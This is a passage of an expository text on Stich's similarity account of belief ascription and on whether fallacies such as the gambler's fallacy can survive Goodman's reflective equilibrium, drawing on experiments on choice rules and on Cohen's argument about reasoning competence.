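Suppose Beth says Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury. As a first approximation, Beth means that Andrea has a belief with the same content as the one Beth would express by saying "Lead floats on mercury". A state works as a belief if perception and inference can produce it and it combines with desires to produce action.

It is hard to explain what it means for a sentence to "express" a belief. A sentence could be said to express a belief when the belief causes a sincere utterance of it, but this explanation is circular, because a sincere utterance seems to be just one that the matching belief causes. It also fails for beliefs that nobody has voiced. Probably no one has ever sincerely asserted that Buckingham Palace is filled with pickles, yet we know what it would be to believe it.

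Stich's solution starts from the fact that most of what people say is straightforward, and he assumes that such utterances share a typical kind of cause. Several beliefs may contribute to a single utterance. A woman may say that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta because she thinks you asked, or because she thinks you just said the capital was Abidjan. Her belief about you differs between the two cases, but her belief about Ouagadougou contributes to both, so it plays the central role. For sentences that nobody has uttered, Stich asks which state *would* play this role if the speaker uttered the sentence in the typical way.

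He borrows another idea from Davidson, who treated the word "that" as pointing to the words after it, much as someone might say "The boy went like that" and make a rude gesture. The setting helps fix what those words mean. If Charlie is pacing outside a bank and a friend tells you, "Charlie believes that his girlfriend has gone to the bank," you will take "bank" to mean the financial kind rather than a riverbank.

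Put together, Beth's remark about Andrea works like this:

1. Beth utters "Lead floats on mercury" as a piece of play-acting, without asserting it.
2. Had she uttered it in the typical way, some state of hers would have played the central role in causing the utterance.
3. Beth claims that Andrea is in a belief state similar to that one.

Stich once looked for exact conditions under which two beliefs have the same content, but came to think there were none, so the last step requires only similarity.

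### Three kinds of similarity

| Kind | When two beliefs are similar in this way | A pair that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pattern | They would interact in similar ways with perception, other mental states and behaviour | A sighted person's belief that a ball is red, and a colour-blind person's |
| Surrounding beliefs (Stich calls this "ideological" similarity) | The two people have similar networks of related beliefs | A physicist's belief that E = mc², and an eight-year-old's |
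| Reference | The words the two people would use to express them refer to the same things | A modern American's belief that "Ike" played golf, and a Victorian's belief about another man with that nickname |

Stich treats similarity in causal pattern as basic, because we compare beliefs in the other two respects only if they already work in roughly similar ways. He allows that other features may sometimes matter too.

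Context determines how much each kind counts, as it does for similarity in general. The Soviet Union was more like Canada than Cuba if the subject was climate, but more like Cuba if it was politics. Stich's example for belief is Peter, who doesn't know that he is colour-blind. Working in a shop after Christmas, Peter examines a bright green ball and puts it in the box for red ones. It sounds wrong to say simply that he believed the ball was red, because his odd perception is the point of the story. Later he becomes a night attendant at a chemical factory, with orders to throw the red lever if an alarm sounds. When it does, papers are covering the red lever, so he throws a green one, with disastrous results. It seems natural to say that he believed this lever was red, because that explains why he threw it.

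A standard of similarity can also be very strict. An expert comparing a Rembrandt with a forgery under a microscope would not call them "very similar" if the forger had left out the sitter's earrings. So the account doesn't imply that every belief ascription is loose.

### Mrs T and the nine Daves

Stich's best-known case, from the preceding chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, is that of Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. Some weeks before she died, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she replied that he had been assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was,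 or whether she herself had died. Asked again about McKinley, she repeated that he had been assassinated.

Stich simplifies the case by supposing that she had lost only memories. Nearly everyone he asked said that by this time she did not believe that McKinley was assassinated. Yet the state behind her answer may not have changed at all. Its causal pattern is intact, because if someone could restore the other beliefs she lost, it would combine with them as before and lead her to conclude that McKinley was dead. She also didn't stop believing it on any particular day, but her belief gradually became less like ours.

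Mrs T's case is a problem for anyone who thinks that someone's rationality is enough for us to ascribe a belief to them. She no longer believes that assassinated people die, so she isn't overlooking a consequence of her beliefs. But the case doesn't favour Stich over Davidson or Ludwig, who also think that someone can have a belief only if they have many related ones.

Stich then imagines that Mrs T sees her husband apparently receiving painful electric shocks. She learns that she can stop them by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated, or a green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it almost impossible to deny that she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated.

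A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose her state scores 0.9 for causal pattern, 0.1 for surrounding beliefs and 0.8 for reference. In a conversation about history, the weights might be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, for a weighted total of 0.33. If the buttons change the weights to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the total rises to 0.80.

Stich gives no figures for the weights and leaves it to people who build computer models of the mind to work out how context sets them. This is a weakness, because someone who can choose the weights afterwards can fit almost any judgement. The button case is also less clear than Stich thinks, because Mrs T could choose correctly by matching the instructions to a sentence she remembers but doesn't understand.

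In another series of cases, the surrounding beliefs stay the same but the reasoning fails. Nine men called Dave suddenly lose some of their ability to infer, each more than the one before. The first can no longer chain conditionals together. He accepts that if his wife works late she won't feed the dog, and that if she doesn't feed the dog he must, but he doesn't infer that he must feed it if she works late. The second has the same problem, and he also accepts that his keys are on the desk or in the kitchen and that they aren't on the desk, but doesn't infer that they are in the kitchen. The eighth says "If it's raining, then I should take my umbrella" and sees that it is raining, but still doesn't conclude that he should take it.

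Stich is strongly inclined to deny that the eighth Dave believes what he says about the umbrella, but sees no point in the series at which the men stop having the beliefs they had before. An interpreter who required perfect rationality would have to stop ascribing beliefs at the first Dave, if not earlier. Cherniak's minimal condition fits the series better, since it allows for a vague threshold. The similarity account also explains why we become gradually less comfortable ascribing beliefs before any threshold.

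### Explaining what charity explains

Dennett's best evidence that believers must be rational was that blatant inconsistency makes us doubt an interpretation. In his 1985 paper, Stich argues that the speaker's irrationality raises this doubt only because it makes the speaker unlike us. We can comfortably ascribe errors that we can imagine making ourselves. But we can't imagine sincerely saying in one breath that the bakery is open and that it is shut, so we have no state of our own to compare with the speaker's.

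The two explanations often give the same result, so the useful tests are cases where people are similar to us but not rational, or the reverse. Familiar mistakes are one such test. Students who fail Wason's selection task reason badly, but we readily say what they believe about the cards, and we credit them with the same beliefs about the instructions as the students who succeed. The similarity account predicts this, and it counts against any rule that requires perfect rationality. It is consistent with a rule that requires believers to be only largely rational.

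A rational mind can still be hard to describe. Stich imagines future scientists with a fruitful new theory, who say things like "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers". They may reason better than we do, but we have no sentence of our own that says what they believe. At most we can repeat theirs, as people do when they report that Heidegger believed that "nothing noths" without knowing what it means. Davidson could accept that the scientists' beliefs are hard for us to describe and reply that we might learn their theory.

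Reports of apparently absurd beliefs are harder cases. According to Stich, Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer widely believe that a cucumber used in certain sacrifices is an ox. First-year philosophy students learn that Bishop Berkeley thought tables and chairs were made of ideas, and many suspect he was mad. Such suspicions often fade as people learn more about the Nuer or about Berkeley's arguments.

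Stich explains both reactions by what we have to imagine. To understand the report about the cucumber, an English speaker must imagine sincerely saying "This cucumber is an ox". The easiest way is to imagine having lost the ability to notice obvious contradictions. After learning more about Nuer life, the speaker may instead imagine having different background beliefs that make sense of the remark, so the report now suggests a sound mind rather than a defective one.

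But either way, the speaker has imagined someone quite unlike us, so it is doubtful that the English sentence still describes the belief. Stich admits that our judgements conflict here. We want to say both that the Nuer believe that the cucumber is an ox and that no English sentence expresses what they believe. He thinks the everyday notion of belief evolved for dealing with people much like ourselves, not for cases like this. Anthropologists avoid the problem by keeping the local word and explaining at length how people use it.

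The cucumber may be a poor example of an absurd belief, though. People can call it an ox in a ritual without thinking it is cattle, just as a child can call a cardboard box a ship and still know it would sink. An interpreter should check whether the speakers believe what they say literally before deciding that their reasoning or background beliefs are very different from the interpreter's own.

### Minds we cannot describe

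If belief ascriptions are claims about similarity to the speaker, the line between true and false ones is vague and depends on who is speaking and why. Suppose a dog called Fido chases a squirrel down an alley and barks at the foot of an oak. We would naturally say that he believes the squirrel is up the tree. But Fido would also chase a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel, and he knows little about the difference between animals and plants. If this matters to the conversation, saying that he believes a *squirrel* is up there no longer sounds right. Stich concludes that the same sentence about the same dog at the same moment can be true in one conversation and false in another.

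A mind could also be so unlike ours that no ordinary sentence of ours would describe its states. Davidson argued that if we can't translate someone's speech, we have no reason to think that they are speaking or have beliefs. Stich objects by imagining a line of people, each with beliefs very like those of the next, with us at one end and someone we can't understand at the other. The person at the far end may still take in information, store it and act on it successfully, perhaps more successfully than we do. It would be parochial to deny that this person has a view of the world.

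Davidson might answer that if each person in the line can understand the next, a patient interpreter could learn to understand the last. Perhaps she could, but her own beliefs and habits of thought might change a great deal along the way. Understanding the last person then wouldn't show that this person reasons well by the standards she started with.

Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, needs a term that covers belief-like states that we may not be able to describe. He uses "cognitive state" for any state whose function is to store information about the world, whether in an ordinary adult, a child, an animal or someone from a very different culture. He uses "cognitive process" just as broadly, for whatever changes these states, including reasoning.

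This vocabulary makes the conceptual argument much less interesting, even if the argument proves that only rational creatures have beliefs. In that case, a student who picks the wrong cards might have no beliefs about them and draw no inferences. But she would still have stored some information, processed it and reached the wrong answer. Psychologists could call this bad cognitive processing instead of bad reasoning, and they would still have all the same questions about it.

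A proof that all *believers* are rational doesn't show how many of the creatures that store and use information are believers, or why it would be bad not to be one. Similarly, someone who counts a sound as music only if it resembles the songs of their childhood can be sure that all music resembles those songs, but they have learned nothing about what people play in other countries or whether it is any good.

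Dennett ties dignity and responsibility to having beliefs and desires, so he would say that much depends on whether someone counts as a believer. But if a small difference in reasoning could remove a person's beliefs and leave almost everything else about them unchanged, it is hard to see why that difference should remove their dignity.

### Does similarity bring rationality back?

A defender of charity can object that Stich's account still implicitly requires rationality. We are fairly rational, so anyone similar enough to us must be fairly rational too. Stich himself explains our reaction to absurd beliefs by saying that our minds filter out obvious contradictions.

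The objection is partly right. A state counts as belief-like only if it combines with desires and other states in ways that sometimes make sense. This requirement is close to Cherniak's minimal rationality, which Stich accepts. Beyond this minimum, the similarity account sets no standard of good reasoning. If everyone neglected sample size, a careful statistician would be harder to understand than anyone else. So the account guarantees at most that the people we find easy to describe reason roughly as we do, and we might all reason badly.

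### Parochial descriptions and the science of the mind

In 1983 Stich thought that this dependence on the observer made ordinary talk about beliefs unfit for science. Psychologists who classified mental states by their content could describe others only so far as those others resembled them, so they would tend to miss what adults, young children, animals and people with brain damage have in common. He proposed instead to classify mental states by their causal roles inside the head, without saying what they are about.

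Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, objects, as Jerry Fodor and Michael Devitt had, that Stich fails to distinguish beliefs from belief ascriptions. Whether a village counts as "nearby" depends on where the speaker is, but the village's location doesn't. Similarly, our descriptions of a belief might be relative to us even if the belief isn't. This is a good objection to inferring from vague descriptions that there is nothing definite to describe. It also makes the conceptual argument harder to dismiss, because if whether someone has beliefs doesn't depend on the observer, rationality could still be part of having them. But the argument would then need evidence about belief itself, which our discomfort in describing strange people would not provide.

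Aydede mainly argues that Stich's alternative has the same faults. The first Dave's state about the dog no longer leads to all the conclusions that ours would, so a psychologist who requires exactly the same causal role must put the two states in different classes. Since no two people reason in exactly the same way, few states would share a class. A psychologist who accepts roughly the same role has to decide which differences matter, so the classification is vague again. Aydede also argues that psychologists could not construct such a theory without first describing mental states by what they are about.

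Research on errors in reasoning seems to need descriptions of what people's beliefs are about, even once the research is complete. Fodor imagined two computer programs, one simulating a chess game and the other the Six Day War, that become identical when translated into the machine's own code. From the code alone, no one could tell whether the machine was calculating about bishops or tanks, or whether its answer was correct. Similarly, to show that someone has made a mistake about Linda, a psychologist must say which statement about her the person judged more probable. A description of causes in the head that didn't mention Linda or banks would reveal no error. Stich's 1985 defence of the psychologists is therefore hard to reconcile with his 1983 proposal.

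Stich later changed his mind about much of this. The philosopher Frances Egan had argued that theories of the mind as a computer need content to connect their mathematics with the abilities they explain, such as seeing. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich suggests that this content may be different in kind from everyday content. On Egan's account, what a state of the visual system represents depends on what it tracks in the environment. Mrs T's memory loss would hardly affect what her visual states represent, though it greatly affects what we say she believes.

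But Stich also accepts that some flourishing scientific research apparently relies on the ordinary content of beliefs and desires. His examples include work on how children come to understand other minds and work in the tradition of Tversky and Kahneman. He had expected all serious psychology to turn into theories of computation, and he now calls that expectation naive.

He isn't sure that they do, because philosophers have hardly studied how explanations in these fields work. If they do, he finds their success puzzling, because everyday content is vague and depends on the observer. People may ascribe the same content to the mental states of Einstein, a brain-damaged patient and a dog. Part of the answer may be that experimenters mostly compare people who resemble both them and each other, and give them all the same instructions. Differences in standards of similarity would then seldom matter.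 This would explain the success of experiments on university students better than the success of research on infants.

Stich also came to doubt that what he, some colleagues and a few graduate students would say about imaginary cases, which was his evidence for the similarity account, was a good guide to what other people would say. The 22-country study of Don gives the account some support. Fewer people ascribed the belief when Don's conduct didn't match his words, as we would expect if a state with fewer of the usual effects on action is less like our own beliefs. But the drop was much larger in some places than in others, so people may not all give those effects the same weight.

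## Reflective equilibrium and the fallacies that can pass it

On Stich's similarity account, people can be easy to describe and still reason badly. But to say that people reason badly, we need a standard of good reasoning. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman offered one in his 1950s book *Fact, Fiction and Forecast*. He held that we reason well if we follow rules that we still accept after comparing them with the particular inferences we are willing to make. If he is right, psychologists can catch people in careless mistakes, but people who reflect carefully and still endorse their rules can't be reasoning badly. His account could therefore come close to making people rational by definition, without any principle of charity.

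In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, Stich and Nisbett (1980) replied with examples of fallacies that people seem to accept even on reflection.

### Goodman's account

Goodman was responding to David Hume's problem of induction. Bread has nourished us in the past, and we infer that it will nourish us tomorrow, though we can suppose without contradiction that it will poison us. Goodman first asked what it would mean to justify this inference. A justification can't guarantee that the conclusion is true, because good inductive arguments sometimes have false conclusions.

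Goodman took deduction as his model. We justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows valid rules, and we justify the rules by showing that they yield the deductions we accept. He admitted that this looks "flagrantly circular", but he thought the circle was harmless because we amend a rule if it yields an inference we won't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't amend.

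Suppose a man of forty accepts the rule that whatever has happened every day of his life will go on happening every day. He has woken up alive every morning, so the rule implies that he will never die. He can't accept this, and he amends the rule so that it also takes account of what has happened to other people. Later he meets two rude waiters and concludes that everyone in the city is rude. This time he keeps his rules, which require more evidence than that, and gives up the conclusion. He is in reflective equilibrium when no such conflicts remain. (The name comes from John Rawls, who used the idea in moral philosophy.)

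Goodman answers Hume that our inference about bread needs no justification beyond following rules that are in equilibrium with our practice. Stich and Nisbett point out that he doesn't say what to do when we can't bring ourselves to give up either the rule or the inference.

Goodman's account can be read in two ways. Reaching equilibrium might be *evidence* that a rule is justified, as a positive test is evidence of pregnancy, or it might be what *makes* the rule justified, as having three straight sides makes a closed figure a triangle. On the first reading, a fallacy that reached equilibrium would be no great problem, because it would be like a false positive on a pregnancy test. On the second reading, false positives are impossible, so a fallacy that reached equilibrium would be a justified rule.

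Stich attacks this stronger, constitutive reading in his 1988 paper on cognitive diversity. He thinks it is probably what Goodman meant, because Goodman wrote that the only justification needed "lies" in the agreement between rules and inferences. Otherwise, Goodman would have described a test without explaining what it tested for.

Stich also takes Goodman to be explaining the ordinary concept of justification, perhaps with a little tidying up. If Goodman had been proposing a new meaning for the word "justified", counterexamples couldn't refute him. But then he wouldn't have answered anyone who wanted to know whether their inferences were justified in the ordinary sense.

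### The gambler's fallacy

A roulette player has bet on the same number all night without success. If she suspects the wheel is crooked, she has a reason to change her bet. On a fair wheel, her number is as likely on the next spin as on any other, but she thinks it is due and bets on it again. She is committing the gambler's fallacy by following the rule that in a fair game, an outcome becomes more probable the longer it fails to occur.

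The rule is tempting because it resembles the fact that a fair die has about a 98% chance of landing on six at least once in 21 throws. But after 20 throws without a six, the chance of a six on the last throw is still one in six.

Stich and Nisbett found the rule in a logic textbook, Henry Coppée's *Elements of Logic* (1874). Coppée writes that if some face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, "the chances of its coming up are stronger and stronger" until they are close to certainty. Coppée was a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania and had presumably thought about the rule more carefully than most gamblers. If the rule was in reflective equilibrium for him, Goodman's account implies that he was justified in following it.

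Similar reasoning sometimes works. Stich and Nisbett point out that the longer someone has waited for a working lift, the more likely it is to arrive in the next few seconds. Likewise, the chance that the first card from a shuffled pack is an ace is about 8%, but if the first 26 cards include no ace, the chance for the next one is about 15%. The reasoning works in these cases because the lift is on its way and the pack is running out of other cards, whereas a die is the same after every throw. Stich and Nisbett suggest that gamblers may be extending a sensible strategy to cases where it doesn't apply.

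Even a fair coin can seem to support the fallacy if people see only short sequences of flips. Suppose someone watches three flips, calculates the proportion of heads among the flips that came right after a head, and repeats this for many more sequences of three. The eight possible sequences are equally likely.

| Three flips | Flips that follow a head | Share of these that are heads |
|---|---|---|
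| HHH | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0% |
| TTH | 0 | none to count |
| TTT | 0 | none to count |

The table contains eight flips that follow a head, and four of them are heads. The average of the six percentages is only about 42% because it gives every set the same weight, although HHH and HHT each contain two of these flips. The average therefore misleadingly suggests that a head makes another head less likely.

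People could also be misled if they notice only whether a pattern appears, not how often. In four flips, a head followed by a tail appears at least once in 11 of the 16 possible sequences, but two heads in a row appear in only 8. The two patterns occur equally often over all 16 sequences, but pairs of heads are bunched into fewer of them, such as HHHH, which contains three pairs.

So a gambler might have reached the fallacy by generalising fairly sensibly from real experience. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity should welcome this explanation. It doesn't make the rule correct, because the chance of a head on the next flip is still one half whatever came before. It also doesn't help Coppée, because he was writing about very many throws, and the bias in the average shrinks as sequences get longer.

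### Tall parents and useless treatments

Stich and Nisbett next ask whether children whose parents are both at the 95th percentile for height for their sex will on average be taller than the 95th percentile, shorter, or about the same. Most people answer about the same, but the correct answer is shorter.

Suppose that men average 176 cm, that the 95th percentile is 187.5 cm, or 11.5 cm above average, and that children are on average two-thirds as far from the average as their parents. Sons of parents at the 95th percentile will then average roughly 7.7 cm above the mean, or 183.7 cm, which is taller than about 86% of men rather than 95%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because very tall parents usually owe some of their height to things they don't pass on, such as a good diet in childhood or a lucky combination of genes.

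Regression to the mean happens whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated. People who predict an extremely high grade average from a very high intelligence score are ignoring it. When psychologists ask people what principle they used to make such predictions, they also leave it out of their answers.

The remaining example concerns quack medicine. Aunt Maude has terrible backaches, spends three months in Dr Snapbone's care, and recovers. Uncle Rupert concludes that Snapbone's treatment helps. But he doesn't know how many people recover without it, or how many of Snapbone's other patients don't recover. Psychologists have given people this information in tables like the one below, but without the last column, which shows the cure rates.

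| | Cured | Not cured | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 581 | 83 | 87.5% |
| No treatment | 287 | 41 | 87.5% |

The treatment makes no difference, but many people conclude that it improves the chance of a cure. Some reason that many treated patients, 581 of them, recovered. Others also count the 83 who didn't and reason that most recovered, which is true but doesn't show that the treatment helped. Both groups seem prepared to endorse the rule that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely.

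Stich and Nisbett have more evidence that people make these inferences than that they would endorse the rules behind them after serious thought. They admit that some of their case rests on anecdote and conjecture. People who explain their answer to an experimenter by stating a bad rule may not have compared that rule with the rest of their beliefs.

By 1988, Stich thought that his argument didn't depend on how such an inquiry would turn out. If being justified means being in equilibrium, no one could be in equilibrium and unjustified. Yet it seems possible for a gambler to reflect for as long as he likes and still keep his rule, and we wouldn't call his inferences justified. Stich's objection now depends much less on psychology, but it depends instead on our judgement about an imaginary gambler, and it has no force against someone who judges the case differently.

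### Further reflection and wider beliefs

A defender of Goodman can reply that these rules only seem to be in equilibrium, because the people who use them haven't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that people can learn to reason better. They ask a gambler whether past throws of a die affect future ones. When he says no, they ask how a long run without a six could then make a six more likely. He usually can't answer, and is then open to the explanation that the throws are independent.

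But they also made a few people doubt the correct view. They argued that a fair coin should produce about as many heads as tails in the long run, so extra tails must follow a long streak of heads. They stopped before converting anyone, for "obvious moral reasons".

This argument has a good answer. If a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, the next 990 flips should contain about 495 heads, making about 505 in 1,000, or 50.5%. The proportion gets close to half without any extra tails, because the early run becomes a smaller and smaller share of the flips. A defender of Goodman can therefore insist that people haven't reflected enough until they have heard this answer too.

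It is hard to say when someone has reflected enough. If reflection is complete only when people have reached the right rules, the account assumes the standard of rightness it was supposed to explain. If it is complete when they have no more doubts, different teachers might lead the same person to different rules. Stich and Nisbett doubt that a valid rule is easier to teach than an invalid one that sounds right, and they suspect that regression is harder to teach than the mistaken alternative.

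A bolder defender could accept that the gambler's fallacy is justified for the people who hold it, though not for us. Stich and Nisbett find it "bizarre" to say this of a craps player in Las Vegas, and they think an analysis of justification should fit how people use the word. Stich later wrote that he had heard the defence in conversation but knew of no one who had dared to publish it.

The defence has some merit, since it seems unfair to blame the player if he has thought as hard as he can. But we can excuse him without approving of his rule. If he kept a record of the throws, he would find that a seven comes up no more often after a long absence, however sincerely he had endorsed the rule. This is a good reason to think the rule itself is at fault.

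Rawls suggested a wider kind of equilibrium, which the philosopher Norman Daniels developed. In wide reflective equilibrium, people's rules of inference must also fit their views about meaning, knowledge, psychology and what the world is like. Such views sometimes change which inferences people accept. For example, intuitionists in mathematics refuse to assume that every statement is either true or false, and Stich thinks it plausible that some of them do so because of their views about knowledge.

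Real counterexamples to this version are much harder to find, because nobody knows what most people would believe after working through all their philosophical opinions. Stich doesn't count that as a strength, and he argues that someone could still reach a wide equilibrium that included a terrible rule. Strange philosophical views might even protect the rule. A gambler who believes that fate always evens out luck can explain how past throws could matter.

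### Experts and the cognitive rebel

Stich and Nisbett first repaired the account by changing whose equilibrium counts. A gambler who has finished reflecting can still consult people who know more about probability. On the expert version, a rule is justified if it captures the reflective practice of the people society recognises as authorities on that kind of inference. Present-day experts reject all three fallacies, so these are no longer counterexamples. Goodman wrote of inferences "we" are willing to accept without saying who "we" are. Someone suggested to Stich and Nisbett that a charitable reader might take him to mean experts, but they thought this unlikely because he never mentions expertise.

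Stich and Nisbett rejected the expert version because of someone they call the cognitive rebel, who says, "I realise that the authorities reject this principle, but I think it is justified and they are wrong." If "justified" meant "accepted by the authorities on reflection", the rebel would be saying that the authorities both accept the principle and reject it. There are good reasons to defer to experts, and Stich and Nisbett say that a man who insists his theorem is valid when leading mathematicians disagree is a fool. But the rebel doesn't contradict himself by disagreeing with the authorities, even if he is unwise to do so.

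Some people who reject the experts' rules are also right. Suppose all the recognised experts of 1874 had agreed with Coppée. On the expert version, a student who called their rule about dice unjustified would have been contradicting herself, even though she would have understood dice better than they did.

Stich and Nisbett therefore proposed that when someone calls a rule justified, they mean that it accords with the reflective practice of the people they think appropriate. For most speakers these are the recognised experts, but a rebel has someone else in mind, perhaps only himself. Stich and Nisbett accept that, on this account, some disputes between rebels and conservatives have no rational resolution, and that "social power, personal style and historical accident" may decide them.

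This makes disagreement hard to understand. If the student says that Coppée's rule is unjustified and her teacher says that it is justified, each is saying whether the rule fits the practice of the people he or she trusts. Their statements could both be true, so they haven't yet disagreed about the rule. Stich and Nisbett can say that they disagree about whom to trust. But the natural way to settle that is to ask which people reason well, and the analysis doesn't explain what reasoning well is.

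Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1983), in *Stich and Nisbett on Justifying Inference Rules*, argued that the proposal faces much the same objections as the accounts it was meant to replace. Stich later conceded the point and described their case, in which a group chooses as its expert a guru who is "as bonkers as he is charismatic". If some wild rule is in equilibrium for the guru, the proposal implies that his followers speak truly when they call it justified, but we don't want to say that they would be rational to use it.

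Returning to the officially recognised experts wouldn't help either, because, as Stich points out, ideology or drugs could lead a whole community of experts to endorse absurd rules. Defining experts as the people whose inferences really are justified would explain justification in terms of itself. Stich came to think that no further repair would help, because even a perfect analysis of our concept of justification wouldn't tell us why we should care about it. Others were more hopeful about Goodman's approach, and L. Jonathan Cohen used a version of it to defend human rationality.

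### What people do when they see the conflict

Psychologists can test part of Stich and Nisbett's conjecture by showing people that one of their judgements conflicts with a rule and seeing whether they give up the judgement or the rule. When Tversky and Kahneman tried something similar, most students accepted the correct argument about the die sequences but not the one about Linda.

The longest series of such tests concerns rules of choice rather than inference. It began in 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais gave the American statistician Leonard Savage hypothetical choices. In a version of Allais's problem, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

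| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky option | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, risky option | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people want the certain million in the first choice but take the risk in the second. This breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore outcomes that are the same whichever option they take. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, and without those tickets the two choices are identical.

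Savage had broken his own principle. He thought about it, changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought that the original answers were reasonable and that the principle was wrong. Goodman's account allows changing either the answers or the principle.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices like these, then gave each person an argument against what they had chosen. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern afterwards. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, note that later, larger experiments had the same outcome. In one of them, 147 people chose for real money, and 60 broke the principle. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 changed their choices to follow it. But 33 of the 87 people who had first followed the principle broke it after reading Allais's argument, so the total number of people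 breaking it hardly changed.

This fits Stich and Nisbett's suspicion that arguments can lead people towards a rule or away from it. But some philosophers and economists think Allais was right, so this doesn't show that a *fallacy* survives reflection.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested several rules, including some that hardly anyone disputes. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

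1. They saw diagrams of rules and said whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them or preferred to choose for themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were.

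About 85% of subjects selected each of the standard rules. Only about 10% selected opposite versions, such as "If you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", so people weren't just agreeing to everything. But those who selected a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. The table shows the main ways subjects dealt with the conflicts.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
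|---|---|---|---|---|
| If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If you choose A over B, still do so when each is mixed in the same way with a third lottery | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
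| Their opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When subjects resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they usually kept the rule and changed their choices, as Savage had. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many of the original choices were mistakes by the subjects' own standards. This supports defenders of Goodman who expect reflection to remove errors.

The rule about beating any given prize gives Stich and Nisbett more support. Breaking it means taking a lottery that is worse by any ordinary standard, but in 21% of conflicts, subjects kept the bad choice and dropped the good rule. They seem to have reached equilibrium while still in error, at least for the moment. But dropping the rule might only have meant that they preferred to choose for themselves. In another 49% of conflicts, subjects kept both the rule and the choice, so they weren't in equilibrium. Some may have been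 tired. Across all the standard rules, subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, although this difference could be due to chance.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed these data to test whether people changed their choices to fit each rule more often than to fit its opposite. They found clear evidence of this only for the first two rules in the table. For some of the others, very few people had both selected and broken the opposite rule, so the reanalysis could easily have missed a real difference.

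They also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the first rule. Participants who had selected and broken the rule revised an average of 21% of their violations to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect was real but much smaller than in the laboratory. Many participants may not have understood the task, since 51% selected the opposite rule.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise their mistakes when a rule involves mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about. They also suggest that people who break the rule about mixing in a third lottery are rejecting it. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. The difference matters a great deal for Goodman, because someone who understands the rule and rejects it may have reached equilibrium, while someone who can't see the conflict has hardly begun to reflect.

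Experimenters can explain the rules more fully, but then they may be changing people's minds rather than finding out what those people would have concluded for themselves. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both the experiments that present arguments and those that present rules as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". None of these experimenters tested the gambler's fallacy. To do so, they would have had to give gamblers the arguments on both sides and enough time to think them over.

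## Whether human reasoning competence can be faulty

Goodman's account of good rules doesn't by itself imply that people reason well. But in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used a similar account to argue that no experiment could reveal bad rules of reasoning in normal adults. His argument doesn't need the principle of charity.

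### One set of intuitions, two theories

Cohen starts by asking how anyone could establish a norm of reasoning. He thinks logicians' evidence consists of intuitions, which are "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge that something is so. If people are told that every shop is shut on Sundays and that today is Sunday, nearly all of them feel that the bakery must be shut. A logician takes many such judgements and works out the simplest set of principles that yields most of them. A few intuitions may not fit, just as real gases depart a little from the ideal gas laws.

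A psychologist can use the same intuitions to describe the ability that produces them. This ability is people's reasoning competence, the underlying system of rules they have, as opposed to their performance, which is what they do under limits of memory, attention and motivation. Cohen's argument then runs as follows:

1. The correct norms of reasoning are the principles in the simplest theory that captures most of people's intuitions about how to reason.
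2. People's reasoning competence consists of the principles in the simplest theory that captures most of those same intuitions.
3. So the norms and the competence contain the same principles.
4. So every error in reasoning is an error of performance.

If a psychologist claimed that people's reasoning competence differed from the accepted norms, Cohen would reply that her evidence must consist of intuitions that logicians had overlooked. Logicians would then have to revise the norms to fit those intuitions. Cohen accepts that people often make mistakes, as a calculator does when its battery is low, and denies only that human reasoning is "faultily programmed".

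The Linda problem is awkward for Cohen. If we simply count people's intuitions about Linda, the theory that captures most of them will let a conjunction be more probable than one of its parts. Cohen can appeal to other intuitions, such as that there can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. But he then has to dismiss most subjects' answer because it conflicts with a principle, which is what the psychologists did.

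### The comparison with grammar

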